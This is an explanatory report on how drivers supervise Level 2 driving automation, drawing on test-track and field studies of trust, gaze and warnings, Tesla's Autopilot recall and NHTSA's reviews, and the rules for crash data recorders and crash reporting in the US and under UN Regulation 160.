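All but one of the 76 drivers kept their eyes on the road throughout the last two seconds. Of those who crashed, none braked, about half never began to steer, and a third never had a hand on the wheel. 95% of them said they had expected the car to act, despite what the researchers had told them, and 77% said they had not realised they needed to act, or had realised too late.

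### Why the drivers waited

Victor and his colleagues concluded that the drivers saw the object but expected the car to deal with it. After the event, 46 drivers reported high trust in the automation's ability to handle it, and 26 low trust. The timing of their reactions supports the conclusion. Both groups typically showed surprise about 7.5 seconds before reaching the object, but the high-trust drivers began to steer 0.8 seconds later than the low-trust drivers, which is 16 metres at 70 km/h. All 21 drivers who crashed were in the high-trust group.

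Pipkorn and colleagues explain the delay with predictive processing, the theory that the brain constantly predicts what the senses will detect, and that people act or change their expectations when a prediction is wrong. *Great expectations* (Engström, Bärgman and Nilsson, 2018) applies this theory to driving. An object in the car's path looks larger as it gets closer. Someone driving manually brakes when it appears to grow faster than expected, but someone who expects the car to brake waits longer before acting.

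This can't be the whole explanation, because 25 of the 46 high-trust drivers avoided the object. Pipkorn and colleagues suggest that the others may have stopped predicting how the car ahead would move and needed time to start doing so again.

The trust ratings are also weaker evidence than they look, because drivers gave them after the event, and someone who has just hit an object may say they trusted the car in order to explain the crash. Pipkorn and colleagues therefore treat trust as associated with crashing, not as a proven cause.

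The drivers who crashed were watching the road at the end, but about 70% of them had paid little visual attention to the road ahead during the half hour before the object appeared.

### Would it happen on a real road?

The test track was empty apart from the two cars, the objects were soft, and the participants knew they were in a study. Pipkorn (2022) explains in *The driver response process in assisted and automated driving* that they all worked for Volvo, though not on automated driving. They may have trusted the car, or the researchers, more than ordinary drivers would in traffic.

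The hidden driver also made the automation look better than many Level 2 systems. A car that drifts in its lane gives the driver regular reasons to correct it and doubt it. Half an hour is short, too, compared with months of ownership, during which drivers may learn a system's limits or grow more confident in it. The 28% crash rate therefore can't be applied directly to everyday driving.

But the drivers could have avoided the object. Pipkorn ran the same event with automation that needed no supervision and asked drivers to take over 18 or 9 seconds before the car would reach the object. None of these drivers crashed, although they had been free to look away before the request. The request gave them time to prepare and made it clear that avoiding a crash was their job.

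Other experiments have found that watching the road is not enough. *Behavioral Research and Practical Models of Drivers' Attention* (2021) describes one in which 75% of participants failed to keep the car in its lane when the automation switched off without warning. In another, even drivers who were watching the road left their lane. The same review reports that 38% of participants in Victor's track research did nothing when the car drifted into the next lane.

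In the simulator study *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, drivers reacted to hazards later with the automation on than when driving manually, and had less time left before a collision. The automation had little consistent effect on how soon they first looked at the hazard, so most of the delay came after that first look. However, simulators may exaggerate such delays because people know they cannot get hurt.

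Some evidence suggests that holding the wheel does help. Pipkorn and colleagues cite a 2017 experiment by Llaneras, Cannon and Green that required drivers to hold the wheel if they ignored visual reminders. This made them better at correcting a car that drifted out of its lane. Holding the wheel may help more when the car steers wrongly than when it fails to brake for an object, because the driver can feel the steering movement and resist it by reflex.

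*Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026), a newer experiment, included a silent failure in every automated trial, in which the simulated car headed towards a collision with a motorcycle. The researchers had told participants that the system was still in development and might cause crashes. This design can test how well people intervene when they have reason to expect a failure, but it cannot reproduce the confidence drivers gain from half an hour of nearly perfect driving.

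Crashes like the one on the test track also happen in traffic. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* describes a Level 2 car that approached roadworks on a well-lit urban expressway in December 2022. The car gave no warning, and emergency braking and steering came too late to keep it from hitting an engineering vehicle. The paper attributes the crash to over-reliance on the automation. But a driver who relies too much on a car may look away from the road, so this crash is weaker evidence for Victor's explanation than the experiment is.

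### Four ways to miss a visible hazard

Wrong beliefs are one of several reasons why a driver with their eyes on the road may fail to supervise.

| Cause | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Looking without noticing | The driver's eyes point at something, but the driver is not aware of it | Missing a motorcycle while searching for a road sign |
| Mind wandering | The driver's thoughts drift away from driving | Planning dinner on a quiet motorway |
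| Cognitive distraction | Another mental task takes up the driver's attention | A hands-free phone call |
| Wrong belief about the car | The driver notices the hazard but expects the car to handle it | Waiting for the car to brake for an object it cannot detect |

Psychologists call looking without noticing "inattentional blindness". In an experiment by Ulric Neisser, people counted the passes in a video of a ball game, and most did not notice a woman walking through the game with an umbrella.

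Cognitive distraction can make drivers look at something without taking it in. *On investigating drivers’ attention allocation during partially-automated driving* (Jalal Eddine, Mulatti and Biondi, 2024) describes a simulator study in which Strayer and colleagues gave drivers a surprise memory test on the billboards they had passed. Drivers talking on a phone were as likely to look at the billboards as other drivers, but recognised fewer of them.

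Jalal Eddine and colleagues used a similar test to see whether Level 2 automation has the same effect. Twenty-seven students and research staff drove a simulator for about ten minutes manually and ten minutes with automation, passing ten billboards each time. With the automation on, they were more likely to look at the billboards and to recognise them later. So the drivers still noticed what they saw, but they paid more attention to things unrelated to driving. However, recognising a famous logo does not show that a driver would notice a stopped car.

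In *Bears in our midst*, Mueller, Cicchino and colleagues (2022) had people drive a Mercedes on public roads for an hour, some with its Level 2 system on and others with it off. Another car, with an oversized pink teddy bear on the back, overtook them three times. The bear wore a high-visibility jacket, according to the companion paper *Teddy bears and driving automation*. Afterwards, the researchers asked the participants whether they remembered the bear.

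Among drivers used to Level 2 systems, those who drove with the automation on remembered the bear better than those who drove with it off. Among drivers new to these systems, those who drove with it on generally remembered the bear worse. Experienced users may have attention to spare for their surroundings, while beginners may need theirs for the system. But the researchers did not randomly assign drivers to the experienced and new groups, so the groups may have differed in other ways too.

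People who remembered the bear better also reported more mind wandering, but this does not show that daydreaming makes drivers more aware. People with good memories may be better at recalling both the bear and their own stray thoughts, and an easy drive may leave time both to notice the bear and to daydream.

Wrong beliefs are different because the driver may be alert and know exactly what is ahead. They are also common outside experiments. IIHS's *Despite warnings, many people treat partially automated vehicles as self-driving* reports on a survey of regular users of Super Cruise, Autopilot and Nissan's ProPILOT Assist. Many said they had needed to take over suddenly because the automation did something unexpected, sometimes while they were doing something they shouldn't have been. Better instructions may help, but most of the drivers on the Volvo track had received classroom training shortly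 before the event.

### Can gaze patterns reveal a driver's state of mind?

Because the direction of a single glance does not show what a driver is thinking, researchers have looked for clues in how gaze moves over time. One measure is gaze entropy, which describes how widely a driver spreads their gaze:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of time the driver spends looking at zone i. A driver who spends 85% of the time looking at the road ahead and 5% on each of three mirrors has an entropy of 0.85 bits. If the share on the road rises to 97%, with 1% on each mirror, entropy falls to 0.24 bits. Low entropy is ambiguous, as is a very high percent road centre, because the driver may be lost in thought or just watching an uneventful road.

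A high entropy value is just as ambiguous, because it does not distinguish a driver who is checking the traffic from one who is looking at the scenery. *Asynchrony of directional auditory warnings and visual information* summarises evidence that drivers using hands-off Level 2 systems spread their gaze more widely but look less often at areas that matter for safety. In the study by Mueller and colleagues, by contrast, people whose gaze was spread more widely on the road remembered the bear better.

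Tivesten, Victor and colleagues (2019), in *Out-of-the-loop crash prediction*, combined several measures from 54 drivers to predict which of them would crash on the Volvo track. They found three warning signs in the period before the object appeared: looking at the road too little, keeping the gaze too concentrated on the road centre, and taking a long time to look up after an attention reminder. The first two are nearly opposites, so a single limit on gaze would miss some of these drivers.

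An algorithm that combined all three signs was very good at identifying the drivers who crashed. Tivesten and colleagues proposed using it in cars with eye trackers to restrict or switch off the automation when a driver was not engaged enough. But all 54 drivers came from the same set of track experiments. With so few people, an algorithm can pick up patterns specific to that group, so the result does not show that this one would work for new drivers on real roads.

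### Pupils, blinks, heartbeats and brain waves

Some signals reflect mental effort or alertness more directly than gaze does. Each also responds to other things:

| Signal | How it can change | What else affects it |
|---|---|---|
| Pupil size | Widens with mental effort | Light, medicines |
| Blink rate | Often falls during a demanding visual task and rises with tiredness | Dry air, contact lenses, conversation |
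| Heart rate | Often rises with mental effort, while the time between beats becomes more regular | Stress, caffeine, illness |
| Brain waves | Slower rhythms often strengthen with drowsiness | Movements of the eyes and jaw |

Such changes are hard to measure in a car. Light can change the pupil's diameter from about 2 to 8 mm, while mental effort usually widens it by less than half a millimetre. If each camera pixel covers 0.4 mm of the driver's face, that widening spans only about one pixel, and the change in light when driving under a bridge can easily hide it. Brain waves are even less practical to measure, because the voltages at the scalp are only millionths of a volt and drivers would usually have to wear electrodes.

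People also differ. Suppose one driver has a normal pulse of 60 beats a minute and another has 80, and a difficult phone call raises each by five. A limit of 70 would miss the first driver's distraction and class the second as always distracted. Software can learn what is normal for each driver, but a fair test must use people who were not in its training data. Otherwise, the software may partly be recognising the person instead of their state of mind.

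What is normal for drivers may also change as they get used to the automation. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety (2023) and the University of Utah studied this by tracking the workload, arousal and attentiveness of Level 2 drivers over several weeks.

Even a perfect measure of effort or alertness would not detect a driver's wrong belief about what the car will do. A calm driver who wrongly expects the car to brake may have the same pulse and pupil size as a calm driver who is ready to brake.

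### Testing how quickly the driver responds

Response time reflects supervision more directly than where the driver looks. Researchers can measure it with a detection task, in which drivers press a button whenever they notice a signal. Jalal Eddine and colleagues cite work by Biondi and others in which performance on such a task declined faster with partial automation than in manual driving.

Greenlee and colleagues used a task closer to supervision, asking people in a simulator to press a button only when a stopped vehicle was in a dangerous position. With the automation on, participants gave more false alarms over time and became worse at telling dangerous vehicles from harmless ones. A driver could therefore respond quickly while judging the situation badly.

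A production car could measure how long drivers take to look up after a reminder, as Tivesten and colleagues did. But an attentive driver gets few reminders, so the car would have little to measure unless it added test signals, which could distract or annoy people. A reminder also prompts drivers to act. The drivers who crashed on the Volvo track got no such prompt from the car when the object came into view, and many were still waiting for the car to act.

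## Do monitoring and warnings change what drivers do?

Most drivers respond to a Level 2 car's warnings within seconds, but over several weeks they learn how much they can do before the warnings become unpleasant. Researchers have recorded both effects with cameras in cars that people used for ordinary trips. None of these field studies measured whether the warnings prevented crashes.

### How attention slips when the car steers

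Drivers can relax as soon as the automation comes on. *Visual attention and steering wheel control* reports on 16 Tesla owners driving on free-flowing highways. Immediately after switching on Autopilot, they looked down and at the centre screen more, and the proportion of hands-free driving rose by 32%. Boredom after a long stretch of monitoring cannot explain such a quick change.

In *A model for naturalistic glance behavior around Tesla Autopilot disengagements* (2021), Morando, Gershon and colleagues built a statistical model of drivers' glances from 290 occasions when a driver switched Autopilot off without an emergency. Headlines claimed that the study had found all Tesla drivers inattentive. CleanTechnica's *MIT study on Tesla Autopilot users highlights eye patterns* (2021) rightly objected that a change in glances does not automatically mean distraction. The study also covered only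 the moments around a planned takeover, which may not be typical of the whole trip.

Longer trials show how behaviour changes as drivers get used to a car. *Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial* (Reagan, Teoh and colleagues, 2021) studied 20 volunteers. Half drove a car with adaptive cruise control alone, and half drove a Volvo S90 that also had Pilot Assist, Volvo's Level 2 system. The researchers counted drivers as disengaged when they handled electronics or took both hands off the wheel.

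At first, Pilot Assist made little or no difference to how engaged drivers were. After a month, drivers were more than twice as likely to be disengaged while using it as they had been at the start, according to IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation*. They were also 12 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel as when driving manually, the lead researcher told Automotive Fleet.

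*Rinse and repeat* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2024) extended the Volvo trial to 29 drivers around Boston. The journal version is *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers* (2025). Volvo updated the cars' software twice during the project, so the researchers divided the drivers into three groups. The table shows the share of highway driving time each group spent on tasks such as using a phone, pressing buttons, eating or grooming.

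| Group | Manual, weeks 1–2 | Pilot Assist, weeks 1–2 | Manual, weeks 3–4 | Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 | Hours with Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, before the updates | 12.1% | 5.7% | 16.8% | 18.8% | 1.0 |
| B, after the first update | 12.8% | 7.4% | 9.6% | 24.7% | 0.6 |
| C, after both updates | 15.2% | 31.8% | 18.7% | 33.7% | 7.9 |

Drivers in groups A and B at first spent less time on other tasks with Pilot Assist than without it, but by the end they spent more. Group B's figure of 24.7% comes from only about 36 minutes of driving, so it represents about nine minutes of other tasks. Nearly all of that time went to eating, grooming and similar tasks, so one driver eating a single meal could account for much of the increase.

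Group C was the most distracted with Pilot Assist, even though its cars had the strongest warnings. The second update had added a picture of hands on a wheel that turned from amber to red, and tones that became more urgent. But Group C also drove more than twice as far as either other group, and its training stressed the benefits of the automation, while the other groups heard more about its limits, so this result doesn't show that stronger warnings increase distraction.

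The warnings also targeted only hands-off driving. Group C drivers had both hands off the wheel for at most 2% of their time with Pilot Assist, but spent about a third of that time on other tasks. The car measured steering torque, so a driver with one hand on the wheel and a phone in the other could avoid the warnings.

### What drivers learn from repeated warnings

In the most detailed field study of warnings, *Finding windows of opportunity* (2024), Mueller, Gershon and colleagues gave 14 people who had never used a Level 2 system a 2020 Tesla Model 3 for a month. The drivers covered 12,161 miles with Autopilot on and received 3,858 warnings, about one every three miles. Autopilot monitored them through the steering wheel and did not yet use the cars' cabin cameras for this.

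The warnings escalated much like those in the Mountain View car. The first stage was silent, with a flashing light and a message on the centre screen. Tones followed, and in the last stage the car slowed down and locked the driver out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip.

| | Week 1 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|
| First-stage warnings per 1,000 Autopilot miles | 262 | 331 |
| Warnings that escalated, per 1,000 Autopilot miles | 4.2 | 1.5 |
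| Lockouts | 9 | 1 |
| Warnings that began with a hand already on the wheel | 80% | 43% |
| Average time to put a hand on the wheel | 2.77 s | 2.81 s |

Drivers responded to the warnings. They had no hands on the wheel for 48% of the ten seconds before a first-stage warning and 35% of the ten seconds after it. The warning was less effective at returning their eyes to the road. They looked at the road and mirrors 77% of the time before it, 56% during it and 74% after it. Much of the drop came from looking at the centre screen, where Tesla displayed the message, so a silent message on a screen can distract a driver who was watching the road.

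Over the month, drivers also learned to do just enough to keep warnings from escalating. By the fourth week they got more first-stage warnings, but fewer of these escalated, and drivers took their hands off the wheel again about a second sooner after a warning ended. Around first-stage warnings, the share of time with no hands on the wheel rose by 33 percentage points between the first and fourth weeks, and the share spent looking down or over the shoulder rose by 9 points.

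Mueller and colleagues also report that drivers learned to respond faster. First-stage warnings did become about 0.4 seconds shorter, but the time drivers took to put a hand on the wheel hardly changed.

The researchers find this learning encouraging because, if drivers adapt to the timing of the warnings, earlier warnings and faster escalation might shorten their lapses. This is plausible, but the study did not test it. The results also show why a fall in serious warnings is a poor measure of safety. A carmaker that published only the number of lockouts could report a drop from nine to one, even though drivers were holding the wheel less.

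There is little evidence that lockouts deter misuse. Only four drivers had lockouts, and one of them had 12 of the 16. Three of the four tried to switch Autopilot back on during the same trip, in two cases only two seconds after the lockout. The driver's hands were visible in nine of the 16 lockouts, and in eight of those a hand was already on the wheel when the first warning began. In those eight lockouts, the driver may have been resting a hand too lightly for the sensor to detect and not noticing the warnings.

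The study had no comparison group without warnings, so it cannot separate the effect of the warnings from growing trust in the automation or getting used to an unfamiliar car. The researchers also couldn't tell where the driver was looking during about a third of the first-stage warnings, often because of darkness or sunglasses.

### Why Tesla recalled two million cars

While these studies were under way, NHTSA was investigating crashes in which Tesla drivers had failed to react. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) describes its review of 956 crashes in which Autopilot was allegedly in use. The agency set aside 377 because another vehicle was at fault, Autopilot was not fully on or was unrelated to the crash, or the evidence was too weak. The largest remaining category was 211 crashes in which the front of the Tesla hit something in its path, killing 14 people in total.

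For 109 of the frontal crashes, investigators could estimate how long an attentive driver would have been able to see the hazard. That time was at least five seconds in 59 crashes, including 19 in which it was at least ten. Among the 135 incidents with data on the driver's response, the driver braked only in the last second or not at all in 82%, and steered only in the last second or not at all in 78%.

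NHTSA found that these drivers had crashed despite meeting Tesla's monitoring criteria, and concluded that the warnings had not kept them engaged. Drivers could satisfy the monitoring and still miss a hazard that had been visible for several seconds. The review can't show how often the monitoring worked, because it covers only crashes and leaves out drivers who looked up after a warning and braked in time.

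NHTSA compared Autopilot with other companies' systems and called Tesla an "industry outlier" for combining weak monitoring with automation that drivers could use in many places. It also objected that when Tesla drivers tried to adjust the car's course, they felt resistance and then Autosteer switched off. The other systems it tested paused and resumed by themselves, which makes it easier for a driver to stay involved. NHTSA's *EA22002 Close Resume* linked foreseeable misuse to at least 13 fatal crashes.

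On 12 December 2023 Tesla recalled 2,031,220 cars, nearly all those it had sold in the United States, according to Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2023). It accepted that Autopilot's controls might not be enough to prevent misuse. Recall 23V-838 was a software update, which Tesla sent to the cars wirelessly. NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024) lists five changes:

- an option to start Autopilot with one pull of the stalk instead of two, so that steering by accident would switch off the cruise control as well as Autosteer
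- stricter attention checks when the car approached traffic lights or stop signs away from highways
- closer monitoring just after the driver switched Autopilot on
- a one-week suspension after three or five forced shutdowns, depending on whether the car had a usable cabin camera
- larger and higher warnings on the screens of the Model 3 and Model Y

The suspension extends the lockout from one trip to a week. It may deter drivers who repeatedly ignore warnings, but those who respond to each warning just in time, as drivers in Mueller's study learned to do, may never trigger it.

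### Did the recall work?

Four months later, NHTSA opened a review of the recall because it had found 20 crashes involving Teslas with the update: nine frontal collisions, six losses of grip and five in which the driver had apparently switched off automated steering by accident. This number alone doesn't show that the update failed, since even an effective update wouldn't prevent every crash and NHTSA did not yet know how many miles the updated cars had driven.

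NHTSA also had more specific concerns about the remedy's design. Its test centre covered the cabin camera and found no difference in when warnings began between the old and new software. Tesla had also changed the sensitivity of the extra monitoring after a driver switches on Autopilot. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) adds that owners had to opt in to one part of the remedy, the single-pull setting, and could easily reverse it. Testers found that they could change this setting while driving.

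By January 2026, almost 99% of the recalled Teslas had the update, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). This figure doesn't measure whether the update changed drivers' behaviour. NHTSA does not appear to have published a conclusion to its review.

Even a clear result would now apply mainly to older cars, because the review excludes Full Self-Driving (Supervised), the system Tesla sells in place of Autopilot in the United States. NHTSA is investigating that system separately, but over crashes in poor visibility. Land Line's *Tesla 'self-driving' feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation* reports that in nine crashes the system did not detect that its view was poor, or warned the driver only just before impact, which leaves a driver who relies on warnings almost no time to react.

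### Tesla's case for fewer warnings

Tesla has relied less on the steering wheel and more on the cabin camera to check whether drivers are paying attention. It began using the camera for this in some cars in 2021. Since 2024, Full Self-Driving (Supervised) has depended mainly on the camera when it has a clear view of the driver's eyes, so attentive drivers get fewer reminders to touch the wheel. In December 2025, Musk said the latest version would let drivers text in some traffic conditions, although most US states ban texting while driving.

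The field data support dropping some of the torque warnings. In the study by Mueller and colleagues, drivers already had at least one hand on the wheel before 52% of the first-stage warnings for which their hands were visible. A camera that detected when drivers were watching the road could have spared them many needless warnings.

The case for letting drivers text is much weaker. Musk has argued that strict monitoring leads some people to switch the automation off, use their phones while steering themselves, and then switch it back on. This may be true of some drivers, and a distracted driver is probably safer with the automation on. But relaxing the warnings could also encourage texting by people who otherwise wouldn't do it. Judging the trade-off would require data from Tesla on how the change affected total phone use and crashes, not just how often drivers switched the system off.

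Tesla also defends its system with figures showing fewer crashes per mile with Autopilot on than off. The comparison is flawed because drivers use Autopilot mostly on highways, and NHTSA also found gaps in the data. Tesla's cars mainly report crashes in which airbags, seat-belt tensioners or similar safety devices fire, but airbags deploy in only 18% of crashes reported to the police. A car may also fail to report a crash if it has no mobile signal or the crash damages its antenna. NHTSA found Autopilot crashes that Tesla's wireless data had missed.

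Missing minor crashes would not necessarily distort a comparison between Teslas with Autopilot on and off, since the same counting rule applies to both. The omission matters more in a comparison between Tesla's count and all police-reported crashes. Neither comparison isolates the effect of the monitoring.

In September 2026, US Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi asked the transportation secretary to act on videos of Tesla drivers who appeared to be asleep. According to Claims Journal's *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers* (2026), he cited an NBC News report that identified 43 such videos, 17 of them from 2026. He also asked whether NHTSA had tested Tesla's safeguards with an obstructed camera or with drivers who used sunglasses or hats to interfere with detection. The agency's test centre had raised a similar concern about obscured cameras more than two years earlier.

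Videos of drivers apparently asleep are poor evidence of how common the problem is, because nobody knows how many sleeping drivers went unfilmed, and some people may have been pretending. But if even a few are genuine, those cars kept moving with a sleeping driver long enough for somebody to film it. Many Tesla drivers say the systems let them keep their hands off the wheel for long periods, while Tesla maintains that drivers must be fully attentive and keep their hands on it.

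### What would show that monitoring prevents crashes?

Fewer warnings, faster responses and more time looking at the road would all be encouraging, but only a comparison of crash rates could show directly that monitoring prevents crashes. The basic measure is a rate ratio:

R = (crashes / miles with stricter monitoring) / (crashes / miles with the old monitoring)

An R of 0.8 would mean a fifth fewer crashes per mile. Detecting that reduction would take a lot of driving because crashes are rare. For an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need about 350 crashes with the old monitoring and 280 with the new, over equal distances. If drivers crashed once every 5 million miles with the old monitoring, each group would have to drive almost 1.8 billion miles, compared with the roughly 12,000 miles covered by drivers in the Tesla field study.

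Carmakers are much better placed to collect enough data. In its review of the recall, NHTSA asked Tesla for the weekly miles driven on Autopilot by cars with and without the update, and for the number of hands-on-wheel warnings. With a reliable count of crashes, the mileage would give the rate ratio. The warnings would be harder to interpret, because an increase could mean that drivers had become less attentive or that the software had become stricter.

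A simple comparison of crash rates before and after the recall could still be misleading. Tesla released other updates around the same time, including one to reduce crashes on wet roads, and these could lower the crash rate without any change in drivers' attention. Owners who installed the recall update late may also drive differently from those who installed it early.

The best test would be to send stricter monitoring to a random half of the cars first and to the others a few months later, with no other differences in software. Both groups would drive in the same seasons and on similar roads. A carmaker doesn't know beforehand whether stricter monitoring improves safety, which answers the objection that the test would delay a safety improvement for half the cars. Stricter monitoring might prevent crashes by keeping drivers' eyes on the road, or annoy drivers so much that they cover the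 camera.

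## What does the car store, and who can read it?

A 2022 Ford Mustang Mach-E can leave at least five separate records of a drive, but police can read only the one in the airbag module without Ford's help. That record does not have to show whether a Level 2 system was steering. No US law requires the other four, so investigators who want to know what a driver was doing before a crash depend largely on what the carmaker chose to store.

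### Five records in one car

NTSB investigators looked for all five after two Mach-Es with BlueCruise on hit stationary vehicles in San Antonio and Philadelphia in early 2024. Three were in modules inside the car. The other two came from telematics programs, which send data wirelessly to Ford. The NTSB calls these programs Telematic One and Telematic Two.

| Record | What it holds | Readings per second | Period covered | What triggers it | Who retrieved it |
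|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airbag module | Speed, pedals, steering, seat belt, status of automatic braking | 5 or 10 before the crash | 5 seconds before the crash, and the impact itself | A sharp change in acceleration | Police |
| Driver monitoring (DMS) module | Gaze zone, the software's verdict on distraction, pedals, steering, one picture of the driver | 5 | 5 seconds before to 1 second after | The airbag module, hard braking by the driver or automatic braking, if BlueCruise is on | Ford, with a tool from the DMS supplier |
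| BlueCruise module | State of the automation, warnings, vehicles detected, gaze zone, six small pictures of the road | 5 (pictures: 1) | 2 seconds before to 3.8 seconds after (pictures: to 3 seconds after) | Events such as an airbag-module trigger or automatic braking | Ford |
| Telematic One | Speed, location, BlueCruise status, hands and eyes warnings | 1 | Continuous | Driving on a road that Ford has approved for hands-free use | Ford |
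| Telematic Two | Eyes on or off the road, warnings, speed | New entry when something changes | Any part of a trip with BlueCruise on | A change such as a new warning, in randomly selected cars | Ford |

A crash recorder stores data in two steps, which UNECE's *UN Regulation No 160* (2021) calls capturing and recording. It first holds the latest few seconds of data in temporary memory, which it continuously overwrites. When something triggers the recorder, it copies that data to permanent memory. Temporary memory loses its contents when the power fails, so a crash that cuts the power before the copy is complete can destroy the data.

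Ford suggested that a loss of power may explain why the BlueCruise module stored nothing about the San Antonio crash. But the car's hazard lights were flashing when the police arrived, so it still had some power, and the NTSB could not establish why the data was missing. Investigators therefore had no pictures of the road and no record of whether the sensors had detected the stopped car.

The telematics programs had gaps too. Telematic One's data ended five and a half minutes before the San Antonio crash and included no part of the fatal trip in Philadelphia. Telematic Two's data ended closer to the crashes, 6 seconds before one and 23 seconds before the other, but it records only whether the driver's eyes were on the road, not the specific gaze zone.

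Ford had to decrypt the data from the DMS and BlueCruise modules. According to the NTSB, without Ford's help neither its investigators nor the police could even have determined whether BlueCruise was on. Nobody managed to read the module behind the centre screen, because no commercially available equipment could do it at the time.

Drivers must agree to share telematics data when they first activate BlueCruise, but the owner can later opt out and keep using the system. If the owner has opted out, investigators may have only the few seconds of data that the modules store around a crash.

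### Why a crash log cannot show a habit

The DMS module's record of the San Antonio crash contains about 30 readings, taken five times a second over six seconds. The driver had switched the car on roughly 25 minutes earlier, so the five seconds before impact were about 0.3% of the trip. The readings from those seconds show where the software estimated he was looking, but not how he drove earlier in the trip or on other days.

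Suppose two drivers each hit a stopped car during a five-second look at the centre screen. One takes such a look once a month and the other every few minutes, but their crash logs could be identical. A third driver, who reads messages all the way to work, might look up five seconds before a crash and leave a log that shows only attentive readings.

The second driver is much more likely to crash, so a log of a long look away makes it more likely that the driver looked away habitually. If drivers were split evenly between the two kinds, and the second kind looked away 100 times as often, about 99% of these crashes would involve the second kind. But that estimate relies on an assumption about drivers in general, and we cannot tell from the log alone which kind of driver was in this car.

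Crash logs also lack a comparison with normal driving. Klauer and colleagues could link long glances to crashes only because their cameras had also filmed thousands of stretches of uneventful driving. Crash logs might show that most drivers had looked away in the last five seconds, but not whether they did so more than usual. The DMS module's other triggers sometimes record a driver who brakes hard in time to avoid a crash, but this helps only a little.

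Showing a habit requires a longer record, such as the month of commuting data investigators had after the Mountain View crash. Telematic Two data could provide a similar record for a Mach-E, but Ford collects it from only a limited number of cars.

### What the law requires a recorder to store

An event data recorder (EDR) stores a few seconds of vehicle data around a crash. In the Mach-E, it is part of the airbag module. US law does not require cars to have one, but NHTSA estimates that 99.5% of 2021 models could record such data. If a car has an EDR, the federal regulation 49 CFR Part 563 sets the minimum data it must store. The regulation also requires the carmaker to ensure that a tool for reading the data is commercially available, which helps explain why the police could read both airbag modules themselves.

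The original regulation required five seconds of data before a crash, at two readings a second. NHTSA's *Event Data Recorders* (2024) extended this to 20 seconds at ten readings a second. The agency made the change because Congress had ordered it to find the right recording time, and NHTSA's research had found that five seconds was often too short to capture what drivers did before crashing at a junction or running off the road. For a signal such as speed, this raises the number of readings from about 10 to 200.

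Carmakers were supposed to comply from September 2027. They objected that the longer record needed additional permanent memory and larger capacitors, which supply power long enough to save the data if the car's electrical system fails. NHTSA's *Event Data Recorders* (2026) therefore delays the requirement. It will apply to a quarter of each large carmaker's new vehicles with EDRs from September 2028, and to all of them from September 2031.

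NHTSA estimates that the delay will save the industry $36 million to $90 million. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group, replied that the change needed only a little extra memory and minimal new software. The group also said that full compliance would come more than a decade after Congress's deadline for the rule. The industry's concern about backup power is reasonable, given what may have happened to the BlueCruise module, but it doesn't by itself justify four extra years.

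Even in 2031, the regulation will not require recorders to store whether a Level 2 system was on, or anything about the driver's attention. A car could store 200 speed readings from before a crash without storing who or what was controlling it.

The EU requires more information about the automation under UN Regulation 160, whose 01 series of amendments it has made binding. For adaptive cruise control and several kinds of automatic steering, the recorder must show whether each system was off, faulty, on but not controlling the car, or actively controlling it. If both the speed and the steering entries show active control, an investigator can conclude that the car was driving at Level 2.

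UNECE's table of data elements in the 01 series sets a minimum of five seconds before a crash, at two readings a second, for speed, braking and the automation. The text does not support the NTSB's statement that EU recorders must cover 30 seconds. Carmakers may store more than the minimum, but the EU's required record is no longer than the current American one.

| | US, current minimum | US, in all large carmakers' new cars with EDRs from September 2031 | UN Regulation 160, 01 series |
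|---|---|---|---|
| Time before the crash | 5 seconds | 20 seconds | 5 seconds |
| Readings per second | 2 | 10 | 2 |
| Whether automation was controlling the car | No | No | Yes |
| Gaze or driver-monitoring warnings | No | No | No |

UN negotiators are working on a further set of changes, the 03 series, which would begin to fill the last row. One proposal in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R160* would make the recorder keep distraction warnings, and warnings from a Level 2 system's driver monitoring, from the 240 seconds before a collision, and drowsiness warnings from the 600 seconds before it. Under another draft, also published by GlobalAutoRegs, the recorder would list up to five recent distraction or drowsiness warnings, and up to 15 from the Level 2 system on the current trip.

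A list of warnings could reveal a pattern that five seconds of data would miss, though it would not show where the driver was looking. It could have held all seven visual warnings that the Williston driver received in 2016. The negotiators had scheduled more meetings for September and October 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN Regulation No. 160*.

### How regulators learn about a crash

Regulators need to know about a crash before they can make use of the car's recorded data. Since 2021, NHTSA's Standing General Order 2021-01 has required carmakers to report certain crashes if a Level 2 system was in use within 30 seconds of the crash. The order applies if someone died or went to hospital, the crash involved a vulnerable road user such as a pedestrian, an airbag deployed, or a vehicle had to be towed.

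Carmakers originally had one day to report the most serious crashes and five days to report the rest. In June 2025, NHTSA changed the deadline to five days for all of them. In both versions, the reporting period starts only when the company learns of the crash, so a carmaker doesn't have to report crashes it never hears about.

Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later, when the driver posted about it on an owners' forum that Ford staff read. It learned of the Philadelphia crash after a month, when the NTSB called. But the Philadelphia car's emergency-call system had started dialling about two seconds after impact, and a separate telematics program had collected data about the call for Ford. That data covered the airbags but not whether BlueCruise was on, while the two main telematics programs covered BlueCruise but not the airbags.

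The NTSB found large differences in how many incidents companies reported and how they learned of them. From July 2021 to December 2025, Tesla reported 2,439 incidents, about 85% of the total. The next highest company reported 99, Ford reported 35, and nine carmakers reported fewer than ten each. Most of Tesla's reports (83%) came from telematics, while Ford learned of most of its crashes in other ways, such as from drivers.

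The NTSB concluded that crashes involving Level 2 systems were probably underreported, because more than half of the 2023 models from nine large carmakers other than Tesla could steer themselves within a lane. The reported figures therefore do not show that Teslas crash 25 times as often as the next company's cars. A company with poor crash detection also looks safer in the database than one with good detection, so carmakers have little reason to improve detection.

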